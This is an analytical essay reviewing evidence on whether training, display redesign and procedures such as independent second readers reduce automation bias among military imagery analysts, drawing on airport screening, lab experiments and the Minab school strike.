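Airports already train X-ray screeners during real work with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the item learns immediately that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system and use it to identify screeners who miss too many items. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, so screeners might partly learn to recognise the fakes.

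*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But its performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the gain was or whether false alarms also rose. AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners* reports that screeners in San Francisco, whom inspectors tested several times a day, found about 80% of the fakes in covert checkpoint tests. Without a similar group that inspectors tested less often, this figure does not show that frequent testing helped.

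Radiologists face a similar shortage of targets. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Adding scans with known cancers would make cancer seem more common, but the results are less encouraging than those from airports. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen the images. A second reader is already a strong safeguard, so inserted cases might still help someone who works alone.

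Inserting fake threats into live drone video would be dangerous. A fake gunman could draw the camera away from a real one or, at worst, lead someone to order a strike. Inserting them into recorded footage awaiting review would be safer, provided the software revealed the insertion before the analyst sent the report.

### Simulators for US Air Force analysts

The US Air Force has tried simulation instead. *Airmen utilize commercial software simulations to enhance intelligence analysts’ training opportunities*, the service's own account by Cannady, describes a project, which one analyst called Sentinel Sim. While playing an online military game with 55 other people, he took control of a drone and began calling out what he saw, much as he did at work. He and a colleague then adapted the game for training. They spent $60, used computers the unit already owned, and estimated that each extra station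 would cost about $2,000.

The game lets instructors place people and vehicles in a scene, change events during a mission and run the same scenario again. Instructors therefore know what is in the scene and can score every report. Airmen at bases in Virginia and California were developing the idea together, but it was still at the "development and brainstorming" stage. Cannady reports no test of whether the game made analysts more accurate.

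In 2014 the Air Force Research Laboratory was building more realistic human figures for the same purpose. Barber, in *Air Force using avatar technology for training*, describes how researchers scanned people's bodies and recorded their movements 120 times a second, then used the results to animate scenes as a drone would film them. In these scenes, an analyst might have to tell a gun from a cane or notice a bomb under someone's clothes. The researchers recorded people from several parts of the world because they thought gait and other "cultural cues" would help analysts. Analysts asked for more scenarios, which suggests they found the existing ones useful, but Barber gives no before-and-after scores either.

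A simulator's feedback shows only what is true in its own scenes. If its designers make every bomber walk stiffly, trainees will learn that stiff walkers are bombers, and the feedback will reinforce this each time. Testing trainees on real video with known answers could reveal the mistake, which a good simulator score would not.

### Why real answers are scarce

Operational work gives analysts poor feedback. Suppose troops had stopped every vehicle that the analyst in the scoring example reported before the course. The analyst would have heard about all 49 false alarms but not about the 2 threats that drove past. The obvious lesson would be to report fewer vehicles, which would reduce the false alarms, but the analyst would not hear about any additional misses.

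If troops check nothing, the analyst learns even less. Someone who reports 50 "weapons caches" and never hears an objection may feel more certain about the fifty-first, although nobody has searched any of the buildings. Some outcomes also give false confirmation, as when the fireball in Kabul seemed to prove that the car had carried a bomb.

Archived cases can provide better answers. A training school could collect video of vehicles that troops later searched, buildings that someone visited, and aid convoys whose cargo was on record. Investigations of civilian harm would add well-documented mistakes. But these cases are not typical of what analysts see, because people mostly search vehicles that already look suspicious and investigate strikes that seem to have gone wrong. A training set made only from searched vehicles might be full of threats, and one made only from investigations would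 be full of false alarms.

Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, tested how practising on images with many threats affects later searches. In their first study, 36 students practised on 400 simulated X-ray images of luggage and then searched 100 more, 20 of which contained a weapon. The students received feedback but were not told how common weapons would be. A second study used new kinds of weapon in the final test.

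| Practice bags that contained a weapon | Harmless bags wrongly reported, familiar weapons | Harmless bags wrongly reported, new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 42% |
| 50% | 4% | 19% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |

With familiar weapons, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With new weapons, students who had seen a weapon in every practice bag wrongly reported weapons in 42% of the harmless bags. They also caught more weapons than the other groups. In a third study, Madhavan and colleagues showed every group the same number of weapons during practice. The advantage in catching weapons disappeared, but students who had practised only on bags with weapons still raised more false alarms.

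A training set with a threat in every picture is an extreme case, since trainees never learn what a harmless picture looks like. The 50% group is a more realistic warning, because an instructor could easily think an even split was fair. Telling trainees that threats will be rarer at work might not be enough to correct this. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience affect a search differently from those from instructions.

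Copying the real rate of threats in practice images is not necessarily right either. Suppose an analyst with the same sensitivity as in the scoring example (d′ = 2.9) sets the threshold that minimises errors during practice, then keeps it for 1,000 real vehicles, 20 of which are threats.

| Threats in the practice set | Threats caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 harmless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
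| 50% | 18 or 19 | 72 |
| 2%, as in the real set | 11 | 3 |

The better threshold depends on the mission. A school could therefore teach the features with an image set containing many threats and many harmless lookalikes, then move trainees to long, mostly empty clips and score them by the harm each error would do on their next mission.

Testing analysts on rare threats takes a long time because most clips contain no threat. A test with frequent threats is quicker and gives some idea of who will do well when threats are rare. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found a correlation of 0.67 between scores with frequent targets and scores when only one display in ten contained a target. But that leaves more than half of the variation in the rare-target scores unexplained, and a quick test cannot show how much an analyst's threshold for reporting a threat will rise after hours of watching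 empty road.

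## Does training reduce over-reliance on decision aids?

Practice on images teaches people to find targets themselves, but it may not help an analyst who searches only inside the boxes the software draws, or who confirms its label without zooming in. Researchers have tried three kinds of training to reduce this over-reliance: telling people about automation bias, letting them experience the software's failures, and having them practise gathering more evidence before they decide.

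Training can improve one part of the job and leave the rest unchanged. An analyst who learns to open every boxed vehicle at full resolution may accept fewer wrong labels yet still miss every launcher outside the boxes. Most of the experiments also used students at simulated control panels, where a careful check gives a clear answer, which may not be true of a blurred infrared image.

### Telling people about automation bias

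People warned that software makes mistakes may already know it. In the flight-simulator experiment with gauges, students who had the automated aid knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, they thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong prompts. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 0.2 among students who had only the gauges. The students with the aid already underestimated its accuracy, so lowering their opinion of it further would not obviously have helped.

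Training students to rely less on the aid could have made them worse at the task. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. The aid added about 11 correct responses when it was right and led to about 6 fewer when it failed.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether better instruction could reduce the errors. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the aid again gave six wrong prompts and omitted six that it should have given.

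| Instruction | Wrong prompts followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's prompts against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check every prompt | 3.31 |
| You must check every prompt, plus a lesson on automation bias and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

Students who had the lesson followed about a third fewer wrong prompts than those with the usual instruction, but they still followed 43%. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and no form of instruction, including the lesson, made a significant difference to this.

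A likely reason is that people who get a wrong prompt at least know when to check. When a prompt is missing, they can catch the problem only if they keep scanning the gauges, and these students were also using a joystick to follow a moving target. An analyst has the same problem with software that draws boxes around vehicles. Each box is a reminder to examine the vehicle inside it, but there is no reminder to search the unmarked ground.

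Skitka reports that the lesson on automation bias worked better than either of the other instructions. The comparison with the usual instruction looks sound, but the lesson's advantage over a plain order to check everything is less certain. If the three groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 2.59 and 3.31 about one time in seven. Explaining automation bias may therefore have added little to the order.

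The lesson might also have made students suspicious enough to ignore some correct prompts. The published results do not cover this possibility, because they include only the aid's failures. Trained students followed 1.25 fewer wrong prompts. In the earlier experiment, the aid gave 88 correct prompts for every six wrong ones. At that ratio, ignoring 1.4% of the correct prompts would have cancelled the gain, assuming that all errors mattered equally.

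Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong prompts as people working alone. The second student was supposed to monitor the display too, but also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to do. That is fairly realistic for a busy crew, but it is a poor test of whether a colleague whose only job is to check would help.

Another approach is to tell people that they will have to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Those pilots may already have been more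 careful, so the result does not show that an organisation can make people feel accountable by announcing a rule.

The pilots also tended to "remember" instrument readings that they expected but that had not been there. If a course asks analysts afterwards whether they checked a label, they could therefore give honest but wrong answers.

### Letting people see the software fail

Experience with software that works well can lead people to disregard warnings about relying on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. He wrote that he "got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls, although he knew this was not how to use the system. A few weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film died in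 the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot.

Failure training tries to let people experience a decision aid's failures somewhere safe. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested it on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, software was supposed to raise an alarm, name the fault and suggest a repair. The students could check the software's output by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which each appeared for ten seconds.

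The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail. In training, half of them also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. The other half trained with software that worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the software raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

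| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

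Experiencing missed alarms made students much better at noticing the next one, but it did not make them check the software's diagnoses more carefully. About three-quarters of each group accepted the wrong diagnosis. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the groups at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance.

By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned had almost caught up. One failure during the test seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. Analysts might not learn the same lesson as quickly at work, because they rarely get the kind of feedback the students got. An undetected fault in the spacecraft eventually pushed the cabin's oxygen or pressure far out of range, whereas an unmarked missile launcher may drive away without the analyst ever learning it was there.

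Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which the software gave wrong diagnoses during training. The results were the opposite of those in the table. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not check more readings when there was no alarm. People seem to learn which part of the software is unreliable and keep trusting the rest.

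The earlier experiment clearly established that people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked more, but not that they were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis, far fewer than the 74% in the experiment with missed alarms. But the 21%, about five of 24 participants, combines people who had seen failures in training with people who had only had a warning. Even if all five came from the half who had only had a warning, the rate in that half would be about 42%, still well below 74%, so something other than the training must explain much of the difference between the experiments.

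A later experiment tested whether the effects of failure training last a week. Researchers trained 45 people in three groups for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group's software was fully reliable, another's missed faults and the third's misdiagnosed them. When the participants returned a week later, those who had trained with missed faults relied very heavily on the software when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had decided that its alarm was unreliable but its diagnosis was sound. The training had also given the three groups different levels of trust in the software, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

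A school for imagery analysts would therefore need to show trainees vehicles the software missed and vehicles it mislabelled, along with plenty of examples in which it was right. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. If a school saved time by using clips in which the software mislabels three vehicles in ten, when the real product mislabels one in 50, trainees could leave believing that it fails far more often than it does. Neither the missed-alarm experiment nor the test of the automation-bias lesson measured whether training made people reject correct advice.

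More checking will not prevent every error, even if trainees keep it up. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who spotted the software's wrong diagnosis had earlier checked 89% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 49% for students who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had just looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people who make this kind of error notice the contradiction and decide to believe the software, while others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

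These errors call for different training. An analyst who never zooms in on the "launcher" needs a habit of checking. One who sees hay bales on the back of the vehicle but trusts the software's label anyway needs to learn how often the software mislabels vehicles like this one. For an analyst who looks at the hay without registering it, having to write down what is on the vehicle before confirming the label might help, but none of these experiments tried it.

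Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is right if "prevent" means eliminate, but too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect. Training did reduce some errors: the lesson in the flight simulator reduced only errors of commission, and the training with missed alarms in the spacecraft reduced only errors of omission.

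### Practising a better routine

People can learn a habit by following it, without a lecture or a staged failure. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a task closer to surveillance in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants used a machine-learning aid to help them gather evidence about how ships were moving. The study appeared in *Human Factors*, online in October 2025 and in print in March 2026.

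The researchers first required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. They then let participants decide how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid. A naval analyst might train similarly by first watching each suspicious boat for ten minutes and always consulting the software, then choosing when a shorter look is enough.

Once participants had a choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still performed better than in the trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that a short period of enforced good practice can improve later decisions.

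The comparison does not quite establish that, however, because a useful aid should improve performance whether or not anyone has trained with it, and practice on the task would help too. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a comparison group that had the same aid and amount of practice but could choose freely from the start. The published summary also gives no separate results for trials in which the aid was wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about willingness to use an aid than about resistance to its mistakes.

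Willingness matters because people often fail to make full use of good advice. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had 127 people try to detect signals with and without a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. They compared each person's results with the best that anyone could have achieved by combining their own judgement with the aid's. People always fell short, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult.

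An armed force would most want analysts to use software when the pictures are blurred and the software is excellent. If analysts already give the software too little weight in those conditions, a course that teaches only suspicion would make their decisions worse. The enforced routine in the ship experiment is at least aimed at both over-reliance and under-reliance, because it makes people use the aid and also look for themselves.

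### Did training make West Point cadets less trusting?

The most relevant evidence from a military group is the aircraft-identification survey at West Point. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets in 2025 with young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. They did not train anyone, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the survey as evidence that training works.

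According to the paper's tables, cadets changed their answer after receiving advice 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the public. The paper's text instead gives 6.5% and 11.6%, with no explanation for the discrepancy. By either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. These rates again combine right and wrong advice, from both human and software advisers.

The cadets look better when right advice is separated from wrong. In the easier rounds with software advice, they switched to a wrong answer 20 times and the public 143 times. Switches to a right answer have to be estimated. If the advice was right in exactly half of these rounds, cadets made about 29 such switches and the public about 78. The true split could easily differ enough to move the cadets' figure by ten or more. Still, the advice seems to have helped the cadets slightly, but it clearly harmed the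 public.

Skill at the task could explain much of this without any difference in attitudes to software. Cadets had done much better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. Suppose a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the chance that the adviser is right is

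b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

If people believe the adviser is right 75% of the time, this gives 73% for someone with the public's score and 47% for someone with the cadets' score, so only the first should switch. Cadets could therefore follow wrong advice less often simply because they needed advice less.

Kahn and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice pictures are too few to measure skill well. If every member of the public had had the same 52% chance of identifying each picture, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25. Luck therefore accounts for most of the variation in scores, and adjusting for the scores removes only part of the effect of skill. Practice was also easier than the test.

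The same analysis casts doubt on whether lessons about AI explain the gap. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and they scored much higher than the public on the survey's measure of AI background. Yet this measure did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Cadets might have learned something useful that the survey did not measure. The gap might also come from other military courses, the academy's selective admissions, or who chose to take part. The researchers invited 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, but fewer than half completed the survey.

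The three years between the surveys also matter because chatbots came into everyday use in that time. Many cadets had probably already watched AI give confident wrong answers, much like the students who saw failures in training. Far more cadets than members of the public said AI was dangerous. On balance, cadets also disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time does not invalidate the comparison, partly because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But that reason does not address whether trust in AI changed between the surveys. Surveying civilian students in 2025 would have shown how much attitudes had changed outside the academy.

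Cadets switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), a difference that is harder to explain by skill at recognising aircraft. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, and a course on appropriate reliance should teach people to ask how well a system has been tested. However, cadets may have just read the instructions more carefully. The description also didn't indicate accuracy in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were wrong about half the time.

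Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, made a more cautious claim than the one in the headline. He told Defense One that the results suggest training "could be effective", and that the cadets' education is probably not typical of the US military. His caution is reasonable, because the survey gives armed forces a reason to test such training but does not show that it works.

A test of whether training reduces over-reliance would have to assign the training at random. No trial published in 2025 or so far in 2026 appears to have done this with serving military staff. A 2025 trial took physicians who had all received training in AI and randomised which of them got wrong advice from a chatbot. It can show how much wrong advice harms the decisions of trained doctors, but it had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

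## Do better displays and procedures work better than training?

Training helps only if analysts remember the lesson when they need it, which may be on a night shift months after the course. Changing the task relies less on memory. For example, if the screen hides the software's label until analysts have typed their own reading of the image, they have to form a view before seeing the label. Advocates of redesign therefore want armed forces to change the screens and procedures that let biased readings through, and to rely less on training.

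| Change | How it would work | Error it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The analyst records a reading before the software shows its label | Accepting the label without forming a view |
| Independent second reader | Another analyst reads the clip without hearing the suspicion or the first answer | Repeating a colleague's mistake |
| Staged information | The analyst describes the shapes, then learns about the place, then hears the warning | Letting the warning decide what a shape is |
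| Red team | A group argues for another explanation and looks for evidence of it | Searching only for support |
| Disagreement and dates on screen | The commander sees that two analysts disagree, and how old the picture is | Treating a disputed or outdated reading as settled |
| Non-visual check | Someone consults a map, a website or an aid organisation before a strike | Relying on a picture that cannot show what a building is for |

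### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such steps on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Each person worked under two conditions, chosen at random from a set that included no AI, an AI that explained its suggestion, and an AI with a forcing step, such as a wait before the suggestion appeared.

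| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI still did much better. Across all the meals, the steps made no significant difference. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who had the AI but no forcing step. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, that small loss cancelled most of the gain on the rest.

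If the same effects held for other software, a forcing step would improve overall accuracy only when the software was right less than about 79% of the time. With software that is right 98% of the time, the step would add more errors than it removed. It might still be useful before a strike, because accepting a wrong "launcher" label could kill a family, while doubting a correct one may delay the decision by only a few minutes.

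Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to prefer the designs they performed worst with when the advice was wrong, so an armed force that lets analysts choose their display could end up with the one that lets through the most errors. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than ordinary users.

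Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. One possible reason is that looking carefully at a photograph of a meal usually reveals the answer, but no amount of looking reveals a patient's future behaviour. If so, a forcing step could help an analyst who has overlooked hay bales on a "launcher", but it would do little to help one judge the age of a figure too blurred for anyone to tell.

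Recording first answers would also let a unit check whether its analysts were right to change them, in cases where the ground truth later became known.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

An early study with drones suggested that software does not earn the right amount of trust by explaining itself, though designers often hope it will. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience videos, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated search-and-rescue missions. The screen explained what the drones were doing and why.

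In one video, a drone misidentified an object as a person and began to follow it. Workers who saw this video understood 23% of the mission's true status, compared with 62.5% among those who saw a drone respond correctly to mist. Five of the seven experts also believed a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse.

Their design cannot establish that, because every video came with an explanation of some kind. Someone who believed whatever the drone reported would do well on the accurate video and badly on the mistaken one, with or without an explanation. The meal experiment has a similar gap, since people received the explanation and the suggestion together. The drone study does show that people can accept a mistaken report even after looking at the evidence. Of the workers who saw the false detection, 81% said they had checked the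 drone's video or wanted to.

The study also suggests that explanations can overload people. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the workers understood both events from brief explanations and 48% from detailed ones, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the gap. The median workload rating was 66 to 72.5 for videos with one event and about 85 for videos with two events, one of them false. Only about a fifth of the workers who saw two such events looked at both drones' video.

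More recent work suggests that an explanation helps if it makes the advice quicker to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. A fully drawn path is easy to check, and according to *AI Watchdog*, which appears to describe the same research, showing the complete solution worked even better.

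By that standard, "launcher, 93%" is a poor explanation because it gives the analyst nothing to look at. An arrow pointing to the supposed launch tube, with clear pictures of a real launcher and a similar tanker alongside, would at least let the analyst compare the object with both.

Other results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This would help analysts only if the scores were calibrated for the region they were watching. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared three ways of presenting AI-written analysis to people predicting incomes and reoffending, one of which released the analysis piece by piece in random order. Accuracy, over-reliance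 and under-reliance did not differ significantly among the three, which suggests that releasing information in stages does little unless the order is carefully chosen.

### A second reader who has not heard the suspicion

Suppose the analyst from the scoring example, who catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless vehicles, gets an equally skilled colleague. The effect on the results for 1,000 vehicles depends on how independently the two judge each vehicle and what happens when they disagree.

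| Arrangement | Threats caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 harmless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 18 | 49 |
| Two independent readers, and both must say "threat" | 16 | 2 |
| Two independent readers, and either may say "threat" | 20 | 96 |
| The second reader sees the first answer and repeats it | 18 | 49 |

Requiring both readers to agree removes 47 false alarms but misses about two more threats, a much better trade-off than the bias course achieved in the earlier example. But this assumes that the readers' errors are unrelated. Both may misread the same blurred shovel, so the real gain would be smaller.

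Two people working side by side do not necessarily make independent judgements. Pairs did no better than individuals in the flight-simulator experiment or in searches for rare targets.

The reviews before the Minab strike seem to have been close to the case in the last row of the table. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target. They all believed the site was military, and their confidence stayed high at each stage. A commander might have counted these reviews as four or five separate confirmations, though they all relied on one old classification.

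Forensic examiners can keep their readings independent by describing the fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and recording any later change of mind. In the culvert example, an analyst would first report "two men placing a long, thin object in a hole", then learn that farmers were irrigating that night, and finally hear the informant's warning. The commander could then count the warning once, because it would not have influenced the analyst's first report.

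Someone in the crew has to hear the warning early to know which culvert to film, so a practical arrangement would be to tell the sensor operator and the first analyst but not the second. The MITRE experiment with spectral data gives some support for structuring the task like this, since analysts who used a template to record other possible causes accepted fewer false hypotheses. However, the experimenters did not withhold information from the analysts, so the experiment supports the template more directly than it supports staging the information.

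### What a second reading would cost

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). If an independent reading of each target takes 20 minutes, roughly what the MITRE analysts needed for a problem without the template, reading 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours. An analyst who can read carefully for six hours in a shift would get through 18 targets, so covering that day's strikes would take about 56 extra analysts.

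The second reading needs more analysts than the average workload requires, because targets don't arrive at even intervals. Fourteen analysts reading without a break could complete 42 readings an hour. But if targets arrive at random and some readings take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three hours once the queue has settled. With 16 analysts, the wait drops to about five minutes. If an armed force staffed the second reading only for an average hour, the delay would soon make commanders want to skip it.

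A few analysts could do much of the work in peacetime by re-reading the military's lists of fixed sites. The school was such a site, and Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military builds these lists over decades. During the operation, a commander could reserve the second reading for targets that are near homes or schools or have old classifications. If that covered a fifth of the list, three analysts would be just enough, and four would leave some slack. This shortcut is weak because it depends on someone knowing that there is a school nearby.

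The time pressure before the strike was partly a choice. The New Indian Express reports that planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations collapsed. Fakti's *CNN Reveals*, a second-hand summary of anonymous sources, reports that in July, after the school strike, US Central Command approved more than 80 targets using decade-old intelligence so that it could respond quickly to attacks on merchant ships. If that is accurate, neither training nor a procedure would have helped much while commanders could waive the check.

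### Getting doubts to the commander

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the tool was not linked to the database used for choosing targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. Training that analyst to see better would not have helped, because the analyst had already noticed the change.

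Showing the date of the picture might not have been enough either. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites New York Times reporting that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. But Amnesty International found that a wall had separated the school from the base by 2016, according to Military Times. If both accounts are right, even the old picture showed the wall. The label "naval facility" was the most outdated item, so the screen should also show when someone last checked the label and what evidence they used.

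Displays can also show conflicting evidence separately. The interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives people buying from online listings one AI verdict based on the photographs and another based on the written specifications. A targeting screen could likewise show "playground visible" from the image separately from "naval facility" from the database, a conflict that a single combined score would hide.

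A non-visual check could have caught the error too, since the school had its own website. US targeting doctrine includes target vetting, a review of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder describes it as optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for this strike.

A red team would have had a reason to look for the website, because its job is to argue that the building is something else. Its objections are useful only if it objects more often to wrong targets than to correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the team objects to 16 of those and to 98 of the 980 correct ones. Then 16 of its 114 objections are right, so an objection raises the chance of an error from 2% to 14%, easily enough to justify another look. But a commander who notices that most objections are wrong may mistakenly start to ignore them.

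Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official database. The published accounts don't include how often the software misses problems or raises false alarms, so it is unclear whether the new warnings will prevent errors or analysts will learn to dismiss them.

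### Rank and freedom to object

A procedure that brings out a disagreement also has to specify what happens next. Before the Uruzgan attack, imagery analysts reported possible children, and members of the drone crew disputed the reports. A junior analyst in a chat window has little power to delay a strike, and may reasonably fear for their career if the warning is wrong.

One remedy is to let any reader who objects to a strike pause it until someone outside the team has answered the objection in writing, unless the strike is needed for immediate self-defence. Commanders would lose time to mistaken objections and might lose a real target. The rule would work only if there were an outside reviewer. The New Indian Express reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had fallen from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

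Uncertainty can also be left out of intelligence before anyone can object. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their sources were. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

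### Does redesign make training unnecessary?

Critics of bias training say that it moves the blame to operators who have neither the time to check nor the authority to disagree. Minab strongly supports this criticism. The analyst who noticed the change had done the job properly, and the later failures involved databases, staffing and deadlines. Responding mainly by training analysts would focus on the part of the process that had worked.

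Defenders of training reply that procedures fail when people don't understand their purpose. An analyst who regards "answer first" as a nuisance can type "vehicle" every time and wait for the software. The Minab case also supports their argument. According to The New Indian Express, Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence. Palantir says finding such faults is not its responsibility. People who wrongly believe the software has checked the data have less reason to check it themselves. A short lesson could correct that belief, although an on-screen warning reading "source data not checked" might do it more reliably.

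Redesign seems likely to work better than training when analysts lack information or time, because awareness of bias cannot, for example, connect two databases. Its advantage is less clear when an analyst has the evidence and misjudges it. In the meal experiment, redesign reduced acceptance of wrong advice but did not improve overall accuracy, and training analysts to be suspicious might have the same weakness.

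None of these experiments compared training alone, redesign alone and the two combined. The closest is the flight-simulator study of automation bias, which compared an order to check every prompt with the same order plus a lesson. It found only an uncertain advantage for adding the lesson. No group had the lesson without the order, and the display did not enforce the checking.

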